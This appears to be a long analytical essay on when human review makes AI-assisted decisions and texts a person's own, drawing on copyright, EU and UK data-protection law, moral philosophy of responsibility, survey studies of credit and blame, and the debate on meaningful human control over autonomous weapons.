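If a model would give each word of a four-word output a probability of 1 in 16 without human input, the output contains 4 bits of information per word, or 16 bits in all. If a short prompt raises each probability to 1 in 8, each word contains 3 bits and the total falls to 12. The human contribution is the share of bits the input removes, which is (16 − 12) / 16, or 25%. If the person supplies a rough draft instead, each probability might rise to 1 in 2, which leaves 4 bits and raises the contribution to 75%.

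Xie and colleagues tested the measure on news articles, poems and abstracts of papers and patents. Scores were highest when a model polished a complete text, and lower when it worked from a summary, a title or just a subject. The researchers also showed people 1,500 pairs of examples and asked which involved more human contribution. The answers matched the measure in about 96% of cases, but the test left out pairs with nearly equal scores, which would have been the hardest to judge. In real conversations with ChatGPT, a request to rewrite a supplied story in the second person scored 92.9%, while a request for 50 words about a half-elephant, half-mouse animal scored 16.1%.

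In an earlier version of the paper, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that the score falls when the model writes a longer text from the same title, or when the user sets the model to choose words more randomly. Both results fit the Office's view that whatever the person leaves undecided is the machine's contribution.

The measure has serious limits as a test of authorship. It does not account for where the input came from, so pasting in somebody else's novel and asking for light edits would score very high. So would pasting in a phone directory, which nobody can own under *Feist*. The researchers warn that information is not the same as creativity, and that editing, selecting and compiling may matter for copyright even though the measure does not capture them. A text that someone has checked word by word also gets the same score as one nobody has read, unless the checker changes it.

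The same mathematics gives a rough idea of how little information a choice contains. Allen's 624 prompts produced at least 2,496 images. Picking one of 2,496 takes log₂ 2,496, or about 11 bits, as many as answering 11 yes-or-no questions, while a 100-kilobyte compressed image file holds 800,000 bits. This gap seems to support the Office, but a photographer who waits all afternoon and then decides when to press the shutter also supplies only a few bits, and few people would call that decision trivial.

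## The view that the reviewer must be able to change the outcome

Data-protection law is concerned with people such as a driver whom an algorithm has flagged for fraud. On the view behind it, a decision is human only if a person looked at the case and could have decided otherwise, no matter who drafted the decision. Choosing between yes and no supplies at most one bit of information, which is far too little to earn anyone a copyright, but that choice may determine whether the driver can work tomorrow.

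The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives the example of a warehouse employee whom an algorithm flags as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues. A human assessor might quickly notice that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. This helps the employee only if the assessor can find out about the appointment and remove the flag. An assessor who sees only clock-in times will probably agree with the algorithm, even after a careful review.

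The employee needs a reviewer who can listen to an explanation and act on it before the decision takes effect. A signature only gives the employee someone to blame afterwards. The people who design a system cannot foresee every relevant fact, such as a dentist's appointment, so someone has to be able to take account of what they left out. This argument does not assume that people decide better than machines. The Dutch authority accepts that human assessors have biases of their own, which may sometimes be a reason to use an algorithm instead.

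### Article 22 and the regulators' test

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but even then the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation might avoid it by adding a person to the process.

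European regulators said in joint guidelines, last revised in 2018, that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement" and that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. These are three of the four conditions for substantive review. The Dutch data protection authority adds the fourth, enough time, but sets no minimum because the time needed depends on the decision.

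Considering all the relevant data can be demanding, because it may include facts the algorithm never had. The Dutch draft gives the examples of an amount that looks fraudulent because of a misplaced comma and an address field that is empty because the address is protected. A reviewer might spot the comma at level 2, but to explain the missing address they would probably have to contact the person or check another record, which is level 3. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority's final guidance, published in July 2025, still requires assessors to look beyond the algorithm's inputs.

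Authority can also exist only on paper. In another of the Dutch examples, a manager sees at once that an automated warning about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has told the manager how to correct the system. At Poland's public employment services, a handbook warned staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment.

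The Polish case counts against the argument that liability makes people careful. An employee who follows a bad recommendation can blame the system, but one who overrides a good recommendation cannot. If managers investigate only the overrides, the safest course for employees is to approve everything. The Dutch authority says organisations should check the quality of assessors' work without punishing them for a mistaken override. This protects the assessor but leaves the organisation responsible for the error.

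### When the score is already the decision

A reviewer at the end of a process can do little if an earlier step has already settled the result. The EU Court of Justice addressed this problem in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scoring in Germany. As Baum and Laux note, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when others, such as lenders, rely heavily on the score.

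Suppose a bank refuses almost everyone who scores below 600. A bank employee signs each refusal, so the bank could say a person made the decision, and the scoring agency could say it only supplied information. The applicant would then have no rights under Article 22 against either of them. The ruling prevents this by treating the score as the decision.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is operating autonomously and supervise it accordingly. The document offers practical advice rather than legal interpretation.

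One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool. That alone is weak evidence that they had stopped thinking for themselves, because attentive officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In the best-known test of a company's claim to human review, a group of London drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in Amsterdam. Uber had accused some of the drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts without speaking to them, and they asked how it had reached those decisions. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions, so the case depended partly on whether a person had been involved.

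Uber replied that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal. A lower court had accepted that people were involved, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. WageIndicator's April 2023 case summary reports that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to make the ban permanent.

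The court did not have to establish what the Kraków staff had done, because Uber was relying on their work and could not show that it had made a difference. This seems a fair way to handle the evidence, since Uber had the records and the drivers could not see them.

The victory was limited. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had to explain its decisions but didn't have to reverse them, and the court found for only three of the four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. The court also restricted the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticises this restriction in a Dutch law-journal note, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. Austria's data-protection authority had granted an explanation in such a case in 2020.

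Under the Dutch ruling, a small difference in human involvement can therefore decide whether someone gets an explanation. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) warns that people may learn very little about decisions with a nominal human reviewer. But LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on the UK public sector, points out that other laws still require human review and transparency for many decisions outside Article 22.

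In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations of drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, says Uber had blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", so its decision did not depend on the quality of a review. Uber said that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

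### The British and Californian definitions

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful". With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. These regulations could rule out quick approvals or allow them to count.

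The Act also lets organisations automate most significant decisions completely, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and get human intervention. The person who can change the outcome may therefore become involved only after the decision has been made.

Review after a decision could work better than a hurried check beforehand. An applicant who gets a wrong refusal reversed the next day may be better off than one whose refusal an official approved in four seconds. But later review helps only the applicants who complain.

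The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. The rules on automation don't apply to their decisions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A system that gives an officer ten minutes to object and then proceeds arguably provides that opportunity even if the officer is away at the time, so Level 0 might be enough.

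California's rules are more specific about the reviewer. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and using its output without human involvement counts as such replacement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition of human involvement, which requires the reviewer to "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision", to review and analyse that output and "any other information that is relevant", and to have authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

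This definition doesn't mention time. Some commenters asked the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to explicitly require enough time and resources, because they feared companies would do only the bare minimum. The agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B*, a collection of its responses to comments, that analysing an output already includes spending the necessary time on it. Other commenters suggested that a reviewer with the right knowledge should not have to examine each result. The agency rejected that as well, though it said reviewers need not go through "all" information.

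An earlier version of the rules, CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision, such as a score that the reviewer used as a primary factor, but the agency later dropped this. A Californian lender whose staff give great weight to a score can therefore stay outside the rules if those staff also analyse the other relevant information and can depart from the score. In the EU, this reliance might make the score itself an automated decision.

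Levels 0 and 1 clearly fail both the European regulators' test and California's. Level 2 can pass if the file contains everything relevant, but if the reviewer needs facts from elsewhere, the review has to reach level 3. Neither test requires level 4, because a person can decide a case properly without having designed the process that brought it to them.

### Why the person who clicks "approve" may be neither decider nor overseer

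Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Its aim is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights".

Baum and Laux use their distinction between a required sign-off and a veto to compare the two laws. They read the wording of Article 22 as making a person a necessary step in the decision, and Article 14 as requiring an overseer who stands outside the normal process and is prepared and able to step in. They conclude that good oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the sign-off that Article 22 seems to require. They are right about the wording, but the contrast is smaller in practice because regulators and the Amsterdam court have read Article 22 as requiring more than a person's presence.

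A bank employee might have to click "approve" on 600 loan refusals a day without seeing the system's reasons. No refusal goes out without her click, but with 48 seconds for each case and no way to question the result, she could not realistically decide otherwise. Under the regulators' test, she therefore does not make the decision. She isn't overseeing the system either, because she lacks the preparation and information to notice when it goes wrong.

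Now suppose a colleague studies the results each week, notices that refusals in one town have doubled, and stops the system. He has approved no loans but has probably done more for the applicants than she has. He is answerable for how the system runs, but his work does not make any particular refusal his decision, and each refusal probably remains solely automated under Article 22.

The same person can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux warn that someone who takes part in a process may lack the distance to supervise it. They suggest having a separate person review the overall pattern. If events move too fast for anyone to step in, as in a car's emergency braking, a person can still set limits in advance and revise them later.

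The AI Act also gives publishers a reason to have a person review AI-written text. Article 50(4) requires them to label such text on matters of public interest unless it has had human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Giving up the label in exchange for a responsible publisher is reasonable for readers if the reviewer could have found and corrected mistakes, but after a level 1 glance they would have neither a label nor a real check. For example, officials had reviewed South Africa's draft AI policy and a minister answered for it, but a label might have led readers to check the references sooner.

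### Whether an unused power is enough

In Baum and Laux's account, a reviewer who watches without stepping in does not alter the result, but a good reviewer would have stopped a defective one. An unused power to change the outcome is therefore enough if the reviewer would have used it when there was a reason to. A formal right to object does not show that the reviewer would have used it, and a reviewer who has approved 500 recommendations in a row may have checked all of them or none.

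Override rates are the obvious evidence of whether a reviewer can change the outcome. They are often low in public services, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is wrong. If the system errs in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches half of the errors, the reviewer should overturn about five of 500 recommendations. The chance of overturning none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, so a record of no overrides would be alarming. If the system errs only once in a thousand cases, the same reviewer has a 78% chance of overturning none, and the same record would be normal.

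A high override rate isn't reassuring either. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a frequent need for intervention as a sign that the system is not ready for use. Staff given a target for overrides could also meet it by reversing decisions at random.

Planting errors gives better evidence, and the checklist recommends it where it will not harm anyone. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would miss all ten planted ones only about once in a thousand times. But the planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter, because a reviewer who always spots an impossible date of birth may still miss a plausible but false accusation of fraud.

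Organisations can also test what reviewers would decide without the system's help, which the EDPS suggests doing regularly. The Dutch authority suggests adding randomly chosen people to the cases an algorithm has selected for investigation, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone they review is suspicious. A stricter test would show two groups of reviewers the same old cases with opposite recommendations. If each group mostly followed the recommendations it was shown, the reviewers would be adding very little.

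The person affected cannot run any of these tests. A driver whose account is blocked sees one decision and does not know how many others the reviewer approved that morning. The EDPS checklist recommends independent audits and checks on a sample of decision logs, perhaps 10%, that includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. The CPPA says a business cannot exempt itself from California's rules by its own certification, but someone still has to check the business's claim.

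The Amsterdam court's approach is the most practical for an individual dispute because the company must show that its reviewers affect decisions. If applied too literally, it could penalise a company whose system is so accurate that its reviewers have had nothing to reverse. Such a company could still provide results from tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors, or records of reviewers asking drivers for their side of the story before deciding.

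## When checked work is morally the reviewer's own

Under data-protection law, it matters whether a reviewer could have changed the decision, while moral philosophers are more interested in how much praise or blame the reviewer deserves. An official who glances at an AI-drafted report and approves it may deserve serious blame if the report is wrong, but hardly any praise if it is excellent.

### Expressing oneself and answering to others

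In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two things people can mean by calling someone responsible. An act is attributable to a person if it expresses "who she is and where she stands on questions of value", as Levy puts it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. A person is accountable for an act if others may demand an answer for it and impose sanctions, from an angry letter to dismissal. Attributability is narrower than attribution in general, because a court can attribute a brief to the lawyer who signed it without considering what it expresses about the lawyer.

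Watson thought that calling someone's conduct shoddy already criticises them, but that sanctions go further and so have to be fair. He held that sanctions are unfair unless people have "a reasonable opportunity to avoid incurring them", according to The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a graduate student's notes on his paper.

Releasing AI work is clearly the approver's own act, but the content may not be their own. Suppose a charity's director sends out an AI-drafted appeal without opening it. Sending it shows how little she cared about what donors would read, but the letter's reasoning and tone don't reflect her. If the letter contains a false claim, donors can still fairly hold her accountable, because she could have read it. But it would be unfair to punish the bank employee for a wrong loan refusal, because with 48 seconds for each one, she had no realistic way to avoid it.

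Whether a reviewer can justify his approval also depends on who is asking. *Holding others responsible* quotes Watson's remark that a person is responsible "to others for something". A reviewer whose manager told him to approve quickly can cite that instruction to the manager, but it is not a good answer to the patient who relied on the result.

Some philosophers, including Angela Smith and T. M. Scanlon, think attributability is enough for accountability. On their view, the director's carelessness reflects a judgement that her donors were not worth an hour of her time, and the donors can resent her for that. Reis-Dennis (2017), in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, argues that people can deserve blame even for acts that reveal nothing significant about them. That seems right for reviewers. A normally careful doctor who approves one unread letter on a bad afternoon has not shown a callous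 character, but the patient still has grounds for complaint.

### Endorsing the content

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) suggests one way the content could become the reviewer's own. Frankfurt argued that people, unlike other animals, have wants about which of their wants should move them. In his example, one addict craves a drug and wishes he didn't, while another is delighted by his craving. Neither can resist, but Frankfurt concluded that the willing addict takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", as quoted in Pomona College's course notes. He endorses what moves him, so he cannot claim to be a "passive bystander".

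Frankfurt's idea was about desires, but it applies fairly well to documents. A sentence drafted by an AI system can become a person's own if they recognise it as what they want to say. This works best for writing that expresses an attitude, such as a condolence letter. A manager who reads the draft and finds that it says what she feels can send it as her own after a level 2 review, since there are no sources to check. Levels 0 and 1 are not enough, because nobody can endorse a thought they have not read. Endorsement counts for much less in factual work, since a person can sincerely endorse a reference that does not exist.

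A more serious problem is that the draft itself may produce the reviewer's endorsement. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza objected to Frankfurt that brainwashing or subliminal advertising could produce the same harmony between what people want and what they want to want, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. A fluent draft can have a milder effect. Imagine a manager with no settled view on closing a branch office who reads an AI-drafted case for closing it, finds it convincing and signs. She endorses every word, but she might have endorsed the opposite case just as readily. The view may still be hers, since people also get opinions from books and colleagues, but she has a reason to write down her own view before opening the draft, which moves her towards level 4.

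For some work, endorsing it afterwards may never be enough to make it the reviewer's own. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, points to a tradition running through Kierkegaard and Nietzsche in which the thinker's personal engagement is part of what makes something philosophy. Others care only whether the arguments are sound. AI models drafted candidate passages for Loi's own paper, and he accepted or overrode them, which makes the paper a test case. He argues that philosophers will not agree on how much human contribution is enough, so authors should publish a record of the process and let readers judge by their own standards.

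### Control over the approval

Fischer and Ravizza's alternative, set out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), is guidance control. Ovenden's *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) describes its two parts. The process that leads to the action must respond suitably to reasons, and the person must see themselves as the agent of what such processes produce. The process need not respond to every good reason, but the pattern of reasons it responds to has to make sense. For example, someone who would reject a medical leaflet over a wrong phone number should also reject it over a wrong dose.

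A reviewer can have guidance control without the power to change the outcome. Suppose an editor checks an AI-drafted article against its sources and approves it, unaware that the publisher will run it whatever she decides. Under data-protection law, her review would not count as meaningful involvement in the decision. But she would have rejected a bad article, so her approval is her own, and she is responsible for vouching for the article even if not for its publication.

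The level of review needed for guidance control depends on which errors matter. Approving every draft unread is not enough, because the result is the same whatever the drafts contain. A reviewer who reads at level 2 can respond to contradictions and bad arguments, but only a level 3 check lets them respond to invented references. A reviewer can therefore have guidance control over an article's argument but not over its bibliography.

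Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, compare people who lack this control to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken. If the break is not his fault, he is passive about where the boat goes. The bank employee is much like this sailor. A consultant who agrees to approve 600 files a day for a high fee is more like a sailor who broke the rudder himself, and his responsibility traces back to that agreement. Fischer and Ravizza also distinguish being responsible from being blameworthy. The careful editor who misses an expert forgery is responsible for her approval but probably does not deserve blame.

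Fischer and Ravizza hold that people must see themselves as agents to be responsible, a subjective requirement they call one of the "most contentious" parts of their view. A reviewer who sincerely thinks "the system decides and I only click" therefore seems to escape resentment. They would still allow sanctions and incentives for such a reviewer, but it is odd if the attitude that makes a reviewer careless also makes resentment inappropriate. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later drew on guidance control for an account of meaningful human control, with two conditions they call tracking and tracing.

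### Agreeing to answer

A person can also become accountable by taking on a role. A newspaper's editor agrees, by accepting the job, to answer for articles she will never read. This basis for accountability requires only level 0, so it is the moral counterpart of the view that a signature is enough.

Whether it is fair to hold a reviewer responsible depends on how they got the role. In Watson's account, people can avoid sanctions by meeting the demands on them or by staying out of the practice. An editor with a good salary and the authority to hire fact-checkers could have done either, but a trainee whose manager names her as the approver of 500 letters a day can do neither. She may be what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control.

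A role makes someone accountable for work without making its content attributable to them. When Khusela Diko told South Africa's communications minister to return with a policy he could take full ownership of, she presumably wanted more than a promise to take the blame, since he could have made that promise about the draft with the fictitious references.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes none of these grounds seems to apply to anyone. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias says that the operator of an ordinary machine knows from the manual what it will do and, by using it as intended, "signals her acceptance of this responsibility". If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will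 do. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. On Matthias's account, nobody had enough control over the lift to deserve the blame.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, raised the same problem for autonomous weapons by asking who is responsible if one commits what would normally be a war crime. He argued that we could not fairly blame the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself, and concluded that it is wrong to send such weapons into war.

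Matthias considered human review as a solution and dismissed it in a footnote. He was discussing a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist, and he wrote that if a specialist could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. His argument doesn't fully apply to drafting, since a lawyer can usually read a contract faster than she can write one. But thorough checking still reduces the time the machine saves, so an organisation may be tempted to pay for just enough review to have somebody to blame.

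Some philosophers reply that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little, because developers, managers and users all contribute to the harm. Others propose that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. The public could then hold that person accountable, though they might have had no influence over what the robot did.

The best reply for approved work is that negligent review is itself blameworthy. A lawyer who files an invented case may not know it is invented, but he could have found out in minutes. Holly Smith calls such an earlier failure to check a "benighting act", one by which a person culpably leaves themselves ignorant. The lawyer's ignorance does not excuse him, because it is his own fault.

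Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman set a higher bar for blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from something the person knew was wrong at the time. One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* said he had not known that ChatGPT could make up cases. If he also sincerely believed he had done enough research, Rosen and Zimmerman might have to excuse him for the first brief. That is hard to accept, since lawyers know they should read the cases they cite, and many philosophers think it is enough for blame that a person could and should have known.

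Negligence can fill the gap only for errors that a careful review would have found. If a level 3 check would have missed the error, the reviewer was not negligent, and the next candidate for blame is whoever decided to use the system for that work. Blaming someone may also not give the victim everything they wanted. *Responsibility Gaps* notes that a gap can make it difficult to get an apology or an explanation. A reviewer who never read the report can apologise for releasing it but cannot explain why it says what it does.

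### Why careful approval earns less

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), argue that the standards for blame and credit diverge when people use language models. Carelessness is enough for blame, even if the person put little work into the text, but credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice. An AI system may leave little need for any of these.

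Two of the paper's co-authors, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, had described one consequence in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2021). As machines take over skilled work, some good results are no longer anyone's achievement. A translator who becomes a checker of machine translations may help produce ten times as many good pages and be proud of none of them. Danaher and Nyholm regard this as a loss because achievement is part of what makes work meaningful.

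Watson's distinction helps to explain the asymmetry. *Worthy of Praise* argues that praiseworthiness is not the mirror image of blameworthiness in the accountability sense, and that understanding praiseworthiness requires attributability. A reviewer becomes accountable for a text as soon as they approve it, but the text expresses little about them unless they also shaped it. Credit for the text itself therefore usually requires level 4.

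In another respect, blame has stricter conditions than praise. Susan Wolf argued that being unable to act otherwise can rule out blame but not praise. A reviewer who had no time to check does not deserve blame for what she missed, but one who is too conscientious to skip a check still deserves praise for doing it.

### A leaflet with 40 statements

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft a leaflet for patients taking a blood thinner. The draft contains 40 factual statements. Ana skims it for 30 seconds and approves it. At another hospital, Ben spends three hours comparing every statement in the same draft with the prescribing guide.

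If the draft is correct, both hospitals print the same leaflet and it helps their patients equally. Ben deserves no more credit than Ana for its clear explanations, because neither wrote any of it. He does deserve credit for his diligence, though the leaflet's readers can't see it.

Suppose the draft gives a daily dose of 50 milligrams where the guide says 5. Ana's patients may bleed to death, and she deserves serious blame. The hospital may deserve blame too if it gave her 200 leaflets to approve that day, but this need not reduce her blame if she could have objected. Ben finds and corrects the mistake, and may have saved lives. The correction is his own achievement because it took his knowledge and three hours of dull work.

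So the asymmetry holds for the text but not for the checking. A reviewer can deserve a lot of credit for careful checking when there are errors to find, but seldom gets it, because a corrected leaflet looks exactly like one that was right from the start. A log of corrections would help Ben more than being named as the leaflet's author.

The case also raises the problem of moral luck, because Ana acts the same way whether the draft is right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an assassin whose bullet hits a passing bird instead of the target. Some philosophers think he is as blameworthy as a successful assassin. If they are right, Ana deserves as much blame for approving the correct leaflet as for approving the dangerous one.

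### What people judge

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested the asymmetry on 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin had written the post without AI, or had generated it with a standard language model or with one trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post turned out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("all of it").

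When Robin used a standard model instead of writing by hand, participants gave Robin about 25 points less credit in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China. They did not assign significantly less blame in any of the three countries, and British participants assigned 11 points more. One American explained, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." A programming error spoiled the handwritten comparison in Singapore.

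These results support half of the theory. In every version, Robin only skimmed the post, which is level 1, so the experiment did not test how people would judge someone like Ben. Participants also gave Robin more blame than credit when Robin used no AI, so AI seems to have widened an existing gap, although the researchers warn that the blame and credit scales may not be comparable.

With the personalised model, Robin's credit came within 4 to 7 points of that for the handwritten version, a difference that was not statistically significant, even though Robin had done no more work on this particular post. Several participants said that the text reflected Robin's own earlier writing. These findings fit attributability better than a simple rule that credit follows effort.

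*Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) asked each of 155 knowledge workers to imagine writing an academic, professional or technical text with either a human colleague or an AI system, and to rate how much authorship credit the partner deserved for different contributions. The AI system consistently got less credit than the colleague for the same contribution. Together with Robin's lost points, this suggests that some credit disappears, much as Danaher and Nyholm feared, though neither study measured the human's and the machine's shares at the same time.

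People are less strict when the name on the work is their own. Fiona Draxler and colleagues ran two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people wrote postcards to a friend with AI help. Participants did not think they owned or had authored the AI-generated text, but they were less likely to declare an AI system's help than another person's. The researchers called this the AI ghostwriter effect. Yet 43.3% of participants in one study and 61.5% in the other thought that disclosing AI involvement should be mandatory.

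In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. They randomly varied whether the radiologist had used an AI system and, if so, whether it had spotted the problem.

| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Cancer |
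|---|---|---|
| AI found it, radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

The gap between the bottom two rows was not statistically significant, so the radiologist gained little protection when an AI system made the same mistake. The radiologist fared considerably worse when the system was right. Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the system was wrong.

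The jurors may have had a point, because a radiologist who dismisses a warning had a reason to look again that a colleague without the AI system did not. But the strength of that reason depends on the system's accuracy. If half of its warnings are false alarms, dismissing one is often the right call, and a juror who knows how the case ended can easily forget that. Radiologists who expect such juries have a reason to follow the system, as did the Polish employment staff who feared punishment for overrides.

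Judgements like these are good evidence of what reviewers can expect from juries, customers and colleagues, but weaker evidence of what reviewers deserve, because the participants were reacting to short invented stories and usually knew the outcome. Some philosophers, following P. F. Strawson, think facts about responsibility partly depend on how people hold one another responsible, which would give the surveys more weight. But even R. Jay Wallace, who defends a version of this idea, thinks the practice of holding people responsible rests on a commitment to fairness. If jurors blame a radiologist for something she had no fair chance to avoid, they are mistaken by the standards of their own practice, however many of them agree.

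## The view that control matters more than approval: autonomous weapons

A radiologist who doubts an AI system's advice can look at the scan again, but a soldier who presses "fire" because a computer recommends it may have only the recommendation to look at. The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" partly with that soldier in mind. In a 2016 paper for diplomats in Geneva, the group argued from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all, and that someone who presses the button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control either.

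Lawyers and regulators in other fields also reject such approvals, but they usually respond by demanding a closer look at each item. In the weapons debate, many people instead ask what somebody understood and decided before switching the weapon on. Once active, an autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without further human intervention. Each shot is therefore at level 0 on the report's scale, and the question is whether earlier decisions can still put a person in control of it.

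The legal argument starts from international humanitarian law, which governs fighting in war. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions to limit that harm. Article 36 points out that these duties fall on people. A machine that fires at the heat pattern of a tank is carrying out a process whose effects a commander should have judged in advance, not applying the law itself.

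One attack can include many shots, so a commander need not judge each one. But Article 36 worries that autonomous weapons will broaden what counts as one attack. If a commander could treat a month of strikes across a province as a single attack, one legal judgement would cover thousands of targets that nobody had considered, much as one signature at Cigna covered a batch of refusals.

### Limits on area and time

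Article 36 proposed four elements of control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users. They need accurate information about their objective, what the weapon will treat as a target and who else is nearby. They must make their judgement close enough to the attack for that information to be current, and may need to be able to stop a weapon that runs for a long time. Finally, there must be a system for holding people accountable, including those who built the weapon or supplied the information.

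A weapon's predictability depends on its surroundings as well as its design. Suppose a commander checks that a stretch of sea is clear, but civilian boats then enter at random, at an average of one an hour for every 100 square kilometres. If the weapon searches a square 10 kilometres on each side for half an hour, an average of 0.5 boats will enter, and there is about a 61% chance that none will. If the square is 20 kilometres on each side and the search lasts two hours, the average is eight boats, and the chance of none falls to about one in 3,000. The commander has checked just as carefully in both cases but knows much less about what the weapon will meet in the second.

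Article 36 accepted that a large area at sea may be easier to understand than a small one on land, so the right limits on area and duration vary from place to place. It described meaningful human control as a way to structure the debate and did not propose a maximum for either.

### One attack at sea

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They extended Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control from one person to a whole system of people and machines. They set two conditions:

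- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what the system can do, and must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, offers a test case. A US destroyer in the Red Sea launches a loitering munition, a flying weapon that can circle before it dives at a target, towards a suspected hostile vessel. The weapon's AI system tracks the vessel and any small boats nearby, and an operator has to authorise the attack.

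Suppose the commander wants to stop an armed boat and spare fishing crews. If the AI system recognises hostile boats only by their size and speed, it will react the same way to a fishing boat racing out of the area. Even if it picks the right boat today by luck, it fails the tracking condition because it does not respond to whether a boat is armed or fishing, which matters most to the commander. If the commander knows about this weakness and launches anyway, the tracing condition is met and the commander can be blamed.

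The opposite failure is also possible. A well-designed munition might reliably spare fishing boats even though nobody on the ship knows how, and its developers may never have imagined its use in those waters. It would track the commander's reasons, but no one would understand it well enough to answer for what it did.

The operator's authorisation does not determine whether either condition is met. If the screen shows only a blurred shape labelled "hostile", pressing the button does little to meet them. But a commander who had tested the munition, chosen waters closed to fishing and limited the search to 20 minutes might meet both conditions even if no one approved the final dive.

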